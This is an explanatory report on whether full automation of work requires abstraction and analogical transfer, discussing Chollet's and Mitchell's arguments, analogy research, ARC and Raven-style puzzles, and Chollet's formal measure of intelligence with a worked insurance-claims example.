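# Whether automating human work requires abstraction and analogical transfer

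## What does it mean to say that automating work requires abstraction?

Automating work means having a machine do what a person used to do. For most of industrial history, engineers studied the work first and then built a machine around what they had learned, so few situations arose that they had not thought of. Some researchers hold that this approach has a limit. People at work keep running into cases nobody prepared them for, and on this view they cope by drawing a general rule from a few cases and applying it to one that looks quite different. A machine without that ability might take over many jobs but could not take over all of them. Other researchers reply that a system with enough training examples would never need the ability, or that present AI systems, which learn from examples using deep neural networks, already have it.

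Much of the argument comes from François Chollet and Melanie Mitchell. Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, has long argued that skill at tasks is different from intelligence. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, builds and studies programs that make analogies. Neither began by studying the labour market. The link to jobs is clearest in a 2024 podcast interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, in which Dwarkesh Patel kept asking Chollet when, in an ordinary day, a programmer does something that a memorised template could not do.

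### Abstraction and transfer

Abstraction means forming a rule or concept that keeps what several cases share and drops their particulars. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025), a survey of the psychology for people who build language software, uses the stock example of the solar system and the atom. Planets orbit the sun much as electrons, in the schoolbook picture, orbit a nucleus. Abstracting from both gives a "central force system", with open slots for the central object, the object orbiting it and the force that holds them together.

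Analogical transfer means solving a new problem by mapping the relations in a known problem onto it. For example, someone who matches planets with electrons and the sun with the nucleus, and knows that gravity holds planets in orbit, has a reason to look for what plays the same role in the atom, which is electromagnetism. Planets and electrons have almost nothing in common as objects, so the match rests entirely on their roles. Petersen and colleagues distinguish this mapping from retrieval, which means recalling a useful known case. People find retrieval hard when the two cases look different. A solver can skip retrieval when a puzzle shows both cases side by side, but work often requires it.

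Near transfer applies what someone has learned to closely similar situations, and far transfer applies it to situations that differ in surface, setting or subject. There is no sharp line between them. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the concept of a bridge as an example. Recognising another road bridge in a photograph is near transfer, while understanding a bridge loan, a bridge that ants make of their own bodies, or bridging the gender gap is progressively farther. She argues that people make such analogies constantly, and that doing so is not a rare or especially advanced form of reasoning. If she is right, a job can require analogy without the people who do it noticing.

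### Two small puzzles

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised a family of letter puzzles that require almost no knowledge beyond the alphabet. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, according to *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001). They first infer a rule from the change of abc to abd, roughly "replace the rightmost letter with the next one in the alphabet". They then apply that rule to ijk, replacing k with l.

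Other rules fit the change from abc to abd just as well. "Replace the rightmost letter by d" turns ijk into ijd, and "replace every c by d" leaves ijk unchanged. Choosing among the rules is part of the abstraction, because the solver has to decide which features of the example matter and which are accidental.

Applied to iijjkk, the rule as first stated gives iijjkl, which splits the last pair of letters. Most people prefer iijjll because they treat each pair as a unit, so "letter" in the original rule becomes "group of letters". This changes the rule itself, which is more than plugging new values into a formula. Mitchell calls this kind of change conceptual slippage, and she considers finding the right slippage for the context the essence of a good analogy.

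Researchers can gradually increase how much a problem differs from its example. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a set of puzzles that do this, including versions that double the letters, replace letters with numbers or insert an x between letters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same standard of correctness, but notes that the puzzle makers relied on their own intuitions to decide which answer displays abstract reasoning. An answer they mark wrong may come from correctly applying a different rule.

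Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, does something similar with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, an input and an output, and then one more input for which the solver must produce the output, correct in every cell. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, from the organisation that runs the contests on the corpus, includes a tiny specimen in which numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell. A slash separates the top row from the bottom row:

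| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Inducing the rule means seeing that the one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid in every demonstration, and carrying it over means filling the test grid with 8s. A solver who had only stored what happens to 1, 4 and 6 would have no entry for 8. A narrower rule, "take the colour in the left column and spread it", also fits all three demonstrations because the coloured cell is in the left column each time, but it fails on the test grid, where that column has no coloured cell.

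Real ARC puzzles use larger grids and less obvious rules, but solving them takes the same two steps. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) lists the knowledge needed to solve them: what an object is, how to count, and some basic geometry and topology. Chollet left out language so that a system could not rely on what it had read.

### How a deep network learns

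A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers feed it an example, compare its output with the output they wanted, and express the difference as a single number, the error. Gradient descent then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The engineers repeat this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the wanted output is whatever comes next. The training distribution is the range of cases the examples come from, together with how often each kind appears. A network usually does well on new cases that resemble many of its training examples, but people disagree about how well it does on other cases.

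Developers normally freeze a large language model's weights after training, but the model can still use new information in its input. If a user writes that abc becomes abd and then asks about ijk, the model may apply the example without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Patel gave Chollet a much larger example. Google's researchers put a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers into the input of the model Gemini 1.5, which could then translate into the language even though it was not in the training data. Patel took this as a sign of real learning on the spot, while Chollet supposed that the model had found a fitting template in its training data and reused it. Both accounts predict good translations, so the translations alone don't settle which is right.

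### A task, a job, all work

"Automation" can mean that a machine does a single task, that it does everything in one occupation, or that machines do all work, including jobs that arise later. An argument that works for one of these can fail for another. In this report, "full automation" means the third.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) count an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers, and labour as fully automated when that holds for every occupation. They asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a job can qualify while people still do it. They asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply. The aggregate forecast for occupations was about 70 years later than the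 one for tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, and they call the relation between tasks and occupations debatable. At the least, people do not readily infer from the automation of every task that every job can be automated.

O*NET OnLine's *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, a profile in the US government's database of occupations, lists the job's tasks: check claim forms for completeness, contact people for missing information, read the policy to determine coverage, calculate the amount, and pass the claim on for payment or further investigation. Newcomers need between a few months and a year of working alongside experienced staff. Repeating the same tasks is "extremely important" in the job, according to 59% of respondents, and My Next Move's *Insurance Claims & Policy Processing Clerks*, a companion profile for job-seekers, mentions a liking for regular routines.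 Although this repetition makes the job seem well suited to automation by example, the O*NET profile also lists inductive reasoning, the forming of general rules from separate pieces of information, among the abilities the work uses, without recording how often it is used.

Suppose three claims arrive on the clerk's desk. In the first, a burst pipe has ruined a kitchen floor, and the clerk has seen hundreds of similar claims. In the second, the water came from a dishwasher hose, which calls for near transfer at most. In the third, a delivery drone has crashed through a conservatory roof. The policy covers damage from "impact by vehicles", but it was written before anyone delivered parcels by drone. A clerk who has only dealt with cars hitting garden walls can still make progress by analogy. The drone corresponds to the car and its operator to the driver, so the operator's insurer may owe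 the money that the driver's insurer would have owed. The clerk's job also includes referring claims to someone more senior, and the clerk could do that here instead.

### The argument in three premises

Chollet and Mitchell between them supply the parts of an argument that runs as follows:

1. Work contains cases that no training can have covered.
2. Only abstraction and analogical transfer can handle such cases.
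3. Deep learning does not supply abstraction and analogical transfer.

The first two make up the necessity claim that full automation is impossible without abstraction and analogical transfer. A machine that does all work must handle the uncovered cases too, and if there is only one way to handle them, the machine must be able to use it. The claim does not depend on how any particular machine works, so if it is true, it was true in 1950 and will be true of machines built in 2100.

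Unlike the necessity claim, the statement about deep learning concerns one technology at one time. Experiments can test it directly, and a new model can overturn it. Together, the two claims imply that deep learning alone will not automate all work, but the necessity claim does not depend on the statement about deep learning. So whether a model solves every ARC puzzle or none, the result does not show whether jobs need abstraction. People constantly confuse the two claims, and I would guess that this causes a good part of the disagreement.

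In the first premise, "covered" means that the system has been trained on examples of nearly every *kind* of case it will meet. The exact case need not have appeared in training, or a clerk's second burst pipe would not be covered. A case is novel when it differs from everything in training in a way that matters for the right response. Whether the drone is novel therefore depends on the system. It may be new to the clerk but not to a model trained on a thousand news stories about drones. This was roughly Patel's point when he asked why a case must be new to the machine just because it is new to us.

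Chollet gave Patel two reasons for thinking that coverage must run out: the space of possible tasks is infinite, and the world changes every day. The first proves little on its own, since one correct sorting procedure can sort infinitely many lists of numbers. (Chollet uses this example elsewhere to show that a proven procedure does not count as generalising at all.) His argument therefore depends on the second, and he accepts the consequence, telling Patel that memorisation can automate "almost anything as long as it's a static distribution". So by his account, a machine with no capacity for abstraction could take over a job that was stable enough.

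The contentious word in the second premise is "only". In Chollet's version, one needs intelligence, by which he roughly means efficiency at acquiring new skills, as soon as one has to deal with change, novelty and uncertainty. Mitchell writes that people make sense of new situations primarily by making analogies to past ones. Her claim is about people, and it leaves open other ways of handling a novel case, such as trial and error, a cautious default, or calling someone who knows. Defenders of the premise also have to avoid defining "novel" as "impossible to handle without abstraction", because the premise would then be true by definition and we would learn nothing about insurance from it.

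Mitchell wrote in 2021 that no AI system was anywhere close to humanlike abstraction. Chollet told Patel in 2024 that a network trained by gradient descent can only achieve local generalisation, by which he means handling new points from a distribution that training has sampled densely. Both were describing the systems of their day, and test scores have risen a lot since then.

### Who does the abstracting

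A person needs a general ability to learn in order to become good at chess, but a chess program may contain only the results of its programmers' thinking. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) warns against confusing such a program with the intelligence of the people who made it. He therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations the system itself has not met, from developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. A program can score well on system-centric generalisation because its developers foresaw the situations and built in the answers.

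This happened on ARC itself. The winning programs in an early contest searched through combinations of basic, hand-written grid operations until they found one that turned each demonstration input into its output. The search found a rule for each puzzle, but the programmers had already done a fair share of the abstraction by choosing the operations a rule could be built from. A child who learns to add at school also relies on earlier abstraction. The child is memorising a procedure, as Chollet granted, and somebody else worked out that procedure long ago. Training may also do the abstraction for a neural network, if gradient descent compresses many examples into one general rule that the frozen model then applies.

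"Automation requires abstraction" can mean that somebody or something must do the abstracting before the work gets done or, more strongly, that the deployed machine must do it on the job when an unusual case comes in. The weaker reading is hard to deny and rules out very little. In the drone example, the insurer's lawyers write a clause about drones, its engineers add some drone claims to the training examples, and by the following month such a claim is as routine as one for a burst pipe. The machine that processes the claims has done no abstracting. As long as unusual claims arrive slowly enough and somebody upstream handles them, the stronger reading is false for this job.

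Leaving the abstraction to lawyers and engineers isn't an option when the goal is full automation, because their jobs must be automated too. Grace and colleagues include "AI researcher" in their list of occupations, along with truck driver and surgeon. If working out a rule for drones takes abstraction, then some machine has to do it once people no longer do. That machine need not be the one that handles claims, and it need not work out the rule while the policyholder waits.

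## Why might common sense and analogy be needed for ordinary work?

The argument for analogy starts with how people think. When people meet a case like the drone at work, they can usually make some progress on it, and cognitive scientists have spent more than forty years trying to describe how. Their descriptions are precise enough for programmers to turn into software. Concluding that a machine would have to do the same work in the same way requires a separate argument.

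### Matching relations

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner tried to explain how someone who hears "heat is like water" reaches a conclusion about heat. In her example, the hearer uses something they already understand, water in a vessel (the base), to understand a warm house in cold weather (the target). The obvious pairing matches water with heat, the vessel with the house, and the lid with the roof.

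The hearer then drops the objects' attributes, the properties each has by itself. Water is wet and transparent, but we don't conclude that heat is. The hearer keeps the relations between objects, so "the vessel contains water" becomes "the house contains heat".

This still leaves too much to carry over. The hearer knows that the vessel has a lid on top, and also that puncturing a vessel of water makes the water flow out. The second piece of knowledge is plainly the useful one. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she calls systematicity. The lid is just one more fact about the vessel, while the puncture and the flow hang together because one causes the other. Slightly simplified, her notation for this is:

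CAUSE [ PUNCTURE(vessel) and CONTAIN(vessel, water), FLOW-FROM(water, vessel) ]

CAUSE is a higher-order relation: it links whole statements, where CONTAIN links objects. Putting each object's partner in its place gives:

CAUSE [ PUNCTURE(house) and CONTAIN(house, heat), FLOW-FROM(heat, house) ]

So a hole in a heated house lets the heat out. Someone who had never thought about draughts now has a reason to go round looking for gaps. This is the projection of an inference, and it is the reason to bother with an analogy at all. (Systematicity also explains a detail of the solar system and the atom. People carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than a planet, because mass is bound up with attraction and orbits, and they leave behind the fact that it is hotter.)

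These rules depend only on how the statements fit together, not on their being about heat or water, so the same procedure should work for both a plumber and a tax lawyer. It can also mislead both of them. For example, water stays in an intact vessel, but heat passes through an intact wall, so a householder who trusted the analogy completely would seal the windows and skip the insulation. The encyclopedia article *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) therefore treats checking as a separate stage. The inferences must be consistent with each other and with known facts about the target, and sometimes they must also serve the reasoner's goal. Gentner reports that researchers generally agree on the core of this account. She is not a neutral source, but rival computer models share much of it.

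### Building the description

Someone has to write the two descriptions that the procedure compares. The Structure-Mapping Engine, the program built on Gentner's theory, takes situations as logical statements like the ones above. Mitchell objects that real situations do not come divided into objects, attributes and relations. Joe Biden once called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders. To match that with the Golden Gate, a programmer must decide whether "bridge" is a property of the Golden Gate, an object with properties of its own, or a relation between San Francisco and Marin County. If "bridge" relates three things in one description and two things in the other, the program can't pair them. The programmer therefore has to see the analogy first in order to choose descriptions that will match.

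*The Copycat project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) presents Copycat, a program that works on the letter puzzles, as a model of mental fluidity. Copycat builds its descriptions while it looks for the match. It has a network of concepts such as "successor", "group" and "leftmost", and a workspace that holds the letters and the structures it has built on them so far. Many small routines propose groupings and correspondences, compete with each other, and sometimes destroy each other's structures. A number called the temperature measures how poorly the current structures fit together. While the temperature is high, the routines act almost at random. As the structures begin to agree, it falls and the program settles on an interpretation.

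One of Mitchell's puzzles shows why the order matters. If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? "Replace the rightmost letter with the next one" fails, because nothing comes after z in Copycat's alphabet. People offer xyd, xyy or xy, but many recognise wyz as a better answer once they see it. Since abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, they can be treated as mirror images. Then a corresponds to z, "rightmost" becomes "leftmost", and "next" becomes "previous". A solver would have little reason to describe xyz as "wedged against the end" before trying to compare it with abc and getting stuck.

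Mitchell also gives a more everyday example, in which a car makes a clacking noise and then won't start. The timing belt may have slipped or snapped, though a neighbour could also have cut it. A mechanic who considered every possibility equally would never finish, but one who ruled out the neighbour in advance would miss the rare case in which he did it. Copycat's semi-random search gives each possibility as much attention as its promise warrants, and adjusts this as evidence comes in.

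It is hard to say how far apart the two camps are. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle, so one cannot defend a mapping program by supposing that another module will supply the descriptions. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) reply in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that the two processes do alternate, but that researchers can still study each separately. They point to Phineas, a program that learns physical theories by analogy with examples it already has. It starts from a description of, say, a hot brick cooling in water, and alternates between mapping and further analysis, using the Structure-Mapping Engine as one component.

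For automation, the Copycat side has the more important point even if Forbus and colleagues are right about method. The clerk with the drone claim sees the drone as a vehicle partly because she is reading a clause about vehicles, and nobody gives her the claim as a list of logical statements. A machine that could map perfectly but needed a person to describe each claim would leave that person with much of the job. Neither program solves this problem. Mitchell concedes that she and Hofstadter built Copycat's concepts by hand and gave it both situations to compare, so it never had to recall a useful one.

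### Outside the training examples

Mitchell argues that current AI systems without common sense and analogy are brittle, meaning they do well on cases like their training examples but fail, sometimes absurdly, on others. In *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, a 2021 interview in Quanta Magazine, she gives the example of driving. A self-driving car may be unable to handle a situation only slightly different from its training, whereas a person in an unfamiliar situation uses analogies to earlier ones. She thinks fixing brittleness will take something like understanding, and that understanding works through abstraction and analogy.

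Mitchell's best evidence comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle often used in intelligence tests. Each one shows a three-by-three grid of figures that change by some rule along the rows and columns. The last square is blank, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight candidates. She recounts that Barrett and colleagues generated 1.2 million such puzzles to train neural networks. Their best network solved 63% of the test puzzles, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The networks did notably worse when the test puzzles used combinations or values held back from training.

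Zhang and colleagues suspected that the puzzles were too uniform, so they made a more varied set, called RAVEN. The network that had scored 63% got 15% on the new set, and college students got about 84%. Other groups soon raised the machine scores. Then Hu and colleagues noticed that the wrong answers in RAVEN had been made by changing one attribute of the right answer at a time. So if most of the eight candidates are black, and most are pentagons, the right answer is the black pentagon. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the candidates alone, without the grid, and it scored about 90%, higher than the students.

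That episode shows that a high score can come from something other than the intended ability, and that nobody may notice for some time. When Hu and colleagues removed the shortcut, several methods that had done well did much worse. The episode is only weak evidence about whether the abilities are necessary.

*Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a list of published arguments compiled by the research group AI Impacts, summarizes Mitchell's long-tail argument as the claim that the world contains a vast number of improbable situations, which a system may never encounter in training and is likely to handle much worse. Because there are so many of these situations, a system will often encounter one even though each is rare, so failing on them matters more than it would if there were only a few.

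The argument depends on how many kinds of odd cases a job produces, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 1% of the cases in a job are odd, and that they come in 10,000 kinds, each turning up once in a million cases. A million training cases will leave out about 37% of the kinds, and roughly one new case in 270 will be of a kind missing from the training data. Ten million training cases reduce that to about one in two million, so more data practically solves the problem. Now suppose the same 1% comes in a million kinds, each turning up once in a hundred million cases. Ten million training cases will then leave out about nine kinds in ten, and one new case in 110 will be of a missing kind.

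So whether coverage will work depends on how many kinds of odd cases there are and whether training on one kind helps with another, not on the share of cases that are odd. My arithmetic ignored whether training carries over in this way, which is the point in dispute. The long tail is also a separate worry from Chollet's, which is about change, because even stable work can be too varied for anyone to collect examples of all of it.

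### What goes without saying

Common sense is needed in ordinary cases as well as the unusual ones where analogy is supposed to help. Common sense here means everyday knowledge of objects, people, time and causes that people rarely state, and the ability to reason with it. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) begins with questions that sound silly. Could a salad be made with a polyester shirt? If someone sticks a pin into a carrot, is the hole in the carrot or in the pin?

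Davis and Marcus argue that human-level performance in language, vision and robotics requires this kind of common sense, and that progress on it had been frustratingly slow. By 1960, Bar-Hillel was already arguing that a machine translator would need knowledge of the world to decide which meaning an ambiguous word has. A household robot needs the kind of knowledge in the carrot example whenever it picks up a fork. Even the insurance clerk uses some common sense on a routine day. If a claimant says that a burst pipe in the cellar soaked the bedroom carpet, the clerk can tell that something is wrong because water runs downhill, a fact that no policy document mentions.

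A thousand household objects make nearly half a million pairs, and for each pair one can ask which object would pierce the other. Storing every answer separately is impractical. Someone who knows that a hard, pointed object makes a hole in a softer one needs to know only each object's hardness and shape. This is a good reason for a machine to have the rule, but it doesn't show how the machine must acquire it. Gradient descent on a large amount of text might be one way.

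Brenden Lake and colleagues call for two further abilities in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). AI Impacts summarises these as building rich, flexible causal models that can explain the world, and learning to learn, so that lessons from one task carry over to the next. A repairer with a causal model of a boiler can predict what a blocked valve will do without having seen one blocked. A bookkeeper who has used four accounting packages can apply some of what they learned to a fifth.

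Mitchell describes an earlier program of Lake's that gives a small working example of both. It worked with handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. The program treats a character as a procedure for drawing it, which specifies the number of strokes, the smaller movements that make up each stroke, and how the strokes join. From 30 alphabets it learned which strokes are common, where they tend to start and how one follows another. It then received one image of an unfamiliar character, together with 20 candidates drawn by other people, and had to find the candidate that showed the same character. For each candidate, it estimated how probable the new image would be if both came from the same drawing procedure, and it chose the candidate with the highest probability.

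The program could learn a character from a single example because it had a model of what causes characters to look as they do and had learned from earlier alphabets what to expect of a new one. People also helped by providing the recorded pen strokes in its training data and by deciding that strokes were the right parts.

### From people to machines

All of this describes how people cope, or how a program might imitate them. Someone can accept it and still deny that a machine has to work the same way. In a footnote to its list of missing capacities, AI Impacts notes that one can disagree either by denying that a capacity is required or by denying that current methods are unable to produce it. Only the first objection concerns whether the capacity is necessary.

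The simplest reason to deny that analogy is required is that different mechanisms can perform equally well. People add long columns of figures by carrying digits, while a calculator gets the same totals by a different method. The RAVEN network outscored students on a test of abstract reasoning by counting how many candidate answers were black. If an employer had wanted RAVEN puzzles solved, and the puzzles had always come from the same generator, the network would have done the job well.

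Defenders of the necessity claim respond by pointing to rare cases. Two mechanisms that agree on every ordinary case can give different results on an unusual one, as the RAVEN methods did when the wrong answers changed. An employer who had checked the network on ordinary puzzles would have had no warning of this. They argue that when work includes many different unusual cases, each of them rare, matching human performance across all of them would be very hard without whatever makes people flexible.

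I think this answer is a good argument against relying on shortcuts but a weak one against other methods. A system that responds sensibly to a new kind of case must get its information from somewhere. If it relies on past cases, it must use something the old and new cases share, and when they look nothing alike, they can share only relations, which is close to saying that the system must abstract. But there are other sources of information. A physics simulator can work out where the hole is without using any past example of something being pierced, and a robot can push the pin gently and look. The simulator does contain general laws that somebody abstracted, so it is consistent with the weaker claim that abstraction has to happen somewhere, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a machine has to abstract by analogy when the case arrives.

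The standard for machines also depends on whether they replace one worker or all of them. Gentner concludes from the experiments that people rarely transfer a solution spontaneously when the two cases don't look alike on the surface. If so, the average clerk will often miss the analogy between a drone and a car, and a machine could miss it just as often and still replace the clerk. Replacing all clerks, lawyers and engineers is harder, because machines would then have to make the analogies that some of those people now make successfully. Mitchell would object that such experiments miss most of the analogies people make. But if ordinary recognition counts as analogy, it is less obvious that a network which recognises things can't make analogies.

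In 2019 and early 2020, an interviewer asked 25 experts what limitations deep learning had as a route to a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were mostly philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Between them they named 40 limitations. Abstraction was one of five issues that optimists and pessimists both cited to support opposite conclusions. The others were generalisation, causal models, the emergence of planning, and whether a system must learn by intervening in the world.

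Pessimists tended to read the limitations as signs that some essential insight was missing. Optimists tended to think that deep learning would supply the missing abilities as it scaled up, or that intelligence did not require them. The interviewer chose people for the variety of their arguments, so we can't infer from the interviews how many experts held either view. The question's wording also slightly favored the view that the tasks require particular cognitive abilities. It asked for the abilities behind the tasks, whereas Grace and colleagues asked only for the tasks, so an interviewee who thought a machine could do the work without those abilities had to dispute the question's premise before answering.

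### Trying the old examples again

Several of these authors said exactly what machines could not do, so we can check their claims. In the 2021 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell said that none of the systems she had discussed could deal with ARC. That no longer holds for current systems. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model of that name on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. One of the 40 limitations from the interviews was an insufficient ability to build and take apart sentences by grammatical rules, a complaint few people would now make about a language model.

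The bridge example is harder to judge. Mitchell said that a network trained on millions of pictures of bridges could never extend the concept to bridging the gender gap. This is presumably still true of a network trained only on pictures. Language models use the phrase easily, but it is a stock phrase they have read many times, so we can infer almost nothing from their fluency about whether they could have extended the concept themselves.

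The common-sense examples have the same problem. Davis and Marcus used the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer finds his horse's severed head, and viewers infer that he could be killed next. They wrote that such inferences were far beyond anything in AI. People have explained that scene in print for decades, and they have discussed the carrot example since 2015. A model that gets both right may have inferred the answers or learned them from its training data. Once an author publishes an example of what machines can't do, the example and its solution become part of the training distribution, so the example no longer tests what a model can do outside that distribution.

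Mitchell's general complaint still stands. Gentner cites a 2024 comparison in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did substantially worse than people on analogy problems that were not in their training data, though she adds that the area is developing rapidly. Those models are now several generations old. Mitchell also objected in 2021 to the amount of training. In her view, a system that needs thousands of examples to learn one kind of puzzle has already failed, because the purpose of abstraction is to manage with a few. A high score on ARC doesn't address this objection unless we also know how much the system practiced on similar puzzles.

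## Can memorised skills cope with a changing world?

Chollet shares Mitchell's complaint about practice and has built a theory of intelligence on it. If two systems do a task equally well but one needed a hundred times as much practice, he calls that one less intelligent. He argues that the difference matters for getting work done, because a system that depends on dense practice does well only while the future resembles what it practised on. How much this counts against automation depends on how much the work changes.

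### How far a skill stretches

In 2019 Chollet graded systems by how unfamiliar a situation can be before they fail. The narrowest grade is local generalisation, which he describes as adapting to "known unknowns" within a single task. For example, an image classifier that has learned from many photographs of cats and dogs can label photographs it has never seen. Its engineers knew the animals would vary in colour and posture and supplied plenty of examples of that variation.

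Broad generalisation means that a system can handle a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its developers could not have foreseen. One of Chollet's examples is a test he credits to Wozniak, in which a robot walks into a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. In 2019, Chollet doubted that any AI system had reached this level.

Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, so it is closely related to far transfer. Humans were the only example Chollet was sure of, and he did not consider even them general in an absolute sense. For example, people quickly find a near-shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point next.

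These grades roughly match the different senses of automation. Local generalisation is enough for a single well-defined task. Chollet describes broad generalisation as human-level ability in one domain of activity, such as driving or housework, which is about what an occupation requires. Extreme generalisation is needed, if at all, when machines have to take over jobs that don't exist yet. When Patel later asked what a programmer does that needs "extreme generalization", he may have been asking about a higher grade than one occupation requires.

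### Buying skill

In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell wrote that chess seemed to involve reasoning, search, planning and several kinds of learning. Many people expected that a machine would need all of these to play well. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its builders had learned little beyond how to make a chess machine. Chollet concludes that one cannot infer general abilities from skill at chess.

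Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill without improving a system's power to generalise, either by building in knowledge (priors), as Deep Blue's makers did, or by supplying data. For example, a program could use a table that lists situations and the right action for each. When a new situation arrives, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. Such a program can hardly generalise at all, and adding entries never changes how it judges similarity. With enough entries it could still play any video game very well, because the game can generate as many situations as the developers want. In 2019 Chollet thought that deep networks were conceptually much like this table.

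His best example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. These players were deliberately changing the distribution of situations the program faced. Insurance fraudsters would do the same to a program that handles claims, but accidents such as burst pipes would not change in response to it. The example is therefore a better guide to work that involves opponents than to work in general.

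Chollet granted in 2019 that adding data is a fair strategy for someone who only wants skill at the task. So the point he conceded to Patel five years later had been part of the theory from the start.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's formula separates the learner from the program it produces. During training, the learner meets situations from a task, responds and gets feedback. Chollet calls the sequence of these interactions a curriculum. The learner then outputs a "skill program", a frozen piece of software that is tested without the learner. For a neural network, the training procedure is part of the learner and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet attributes intelligence to the learner and skill to the program.

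He measures everything in units of information. H(s) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. For example, the new edition of an insurance policy may run to fifty pages, but someone who has the old edition needs only a short list of edits. Let Sol be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let Start be the learner before training.

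**Priors** are the share of the solution that the learner already has at the start:

P = [ H(Sol) − H(Sol | Start) ] / H(Sol)

This is 0 for a learner that knows nothing relevant and 1 for one that comes with the whole solution inside it.

**Experience** is the relevant new information that the learner receives. For each training step, one works out how much the new data could shorten the remaining description of Sol, then adds up the steps and divides by H(Sol):

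E = sum over steps of [ H(Sol | learner now) − H(Sol | learner now, new data) ] / H(Sol)

Irrelevant data add nothing, and neither do facts the learner has already absorbed. But facts it has seen and failed to absorb count again each time they appear, so E can rise above 1 for a slow learner.

**Generalisation difficulty** measures how far the test departs from the training. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that would have responded perfectly to the training situations:

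GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, Start) / H(Sol)

Chollet defines generalisation difficulty (GD) in words as the fraction of the solution "explained by" TrainSol, but his formula gives the fraction left *unexplained*, and his discussion fits the formula. If TrainSol passes the test unchanged, GD is 0.

Chollet gives a small example of how a program can fit past data and fail later. The training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled False and 0.15 labelled True. One of the shortest rules that fits them is "True if above zero". This rule mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is True. A longer program that stores every past point and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The example is a little at odds with the usual picture of Chollet as an opponent of memory, since the program that stores more of the data does better.

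The whole formula, in words, is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × sum over curricula of ( probability × GD / (P + E) ) ]

The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner to the required skill, and it weights each by its probability. A learner that succeeds on half of its training runs therefore gets about half the credit. "Value" is how much we care about each task, so someone measuring humanlike intelligence can give zero weight to tasks that no human cares about.

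### Two learners and a ready-made program

Suppose the shortest adequate program for sorting water-damage claims is 1,000 bits long, and two learners each start with 100 of those bits. Both train on the same 20 claims. Each claim has 20 relevant bits that no other claim has, for a total of 400.

The fast learner absorbs everything at one reading, so its experience is 400 / 1,000, or 0.4. The slow learner retains only 2 bits from each claim per reading and has to go through the pile ten times. Each claim offers it 20 new bits on the first reading, 18 on the next, then 16, and so on down to 2. That makes 110 bits per claim and 2,200 in total, so its experience is 2.2. Let GD be 0.5 for both, and suppose that both reliably end up settling 95% of test claims correctly. A program that came with the full solution built in does equally well. Value, skill and probability are the same for all three,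 so only the fraction matters:

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Ready-made program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Experience (E) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GD / (P + E) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0 |

By this measure, the fast learner is 4.6 times as intelligent as the slow one, and the ready-made program has no intelligence. An insurer whose claims never change has no reason to prefer one over the others.

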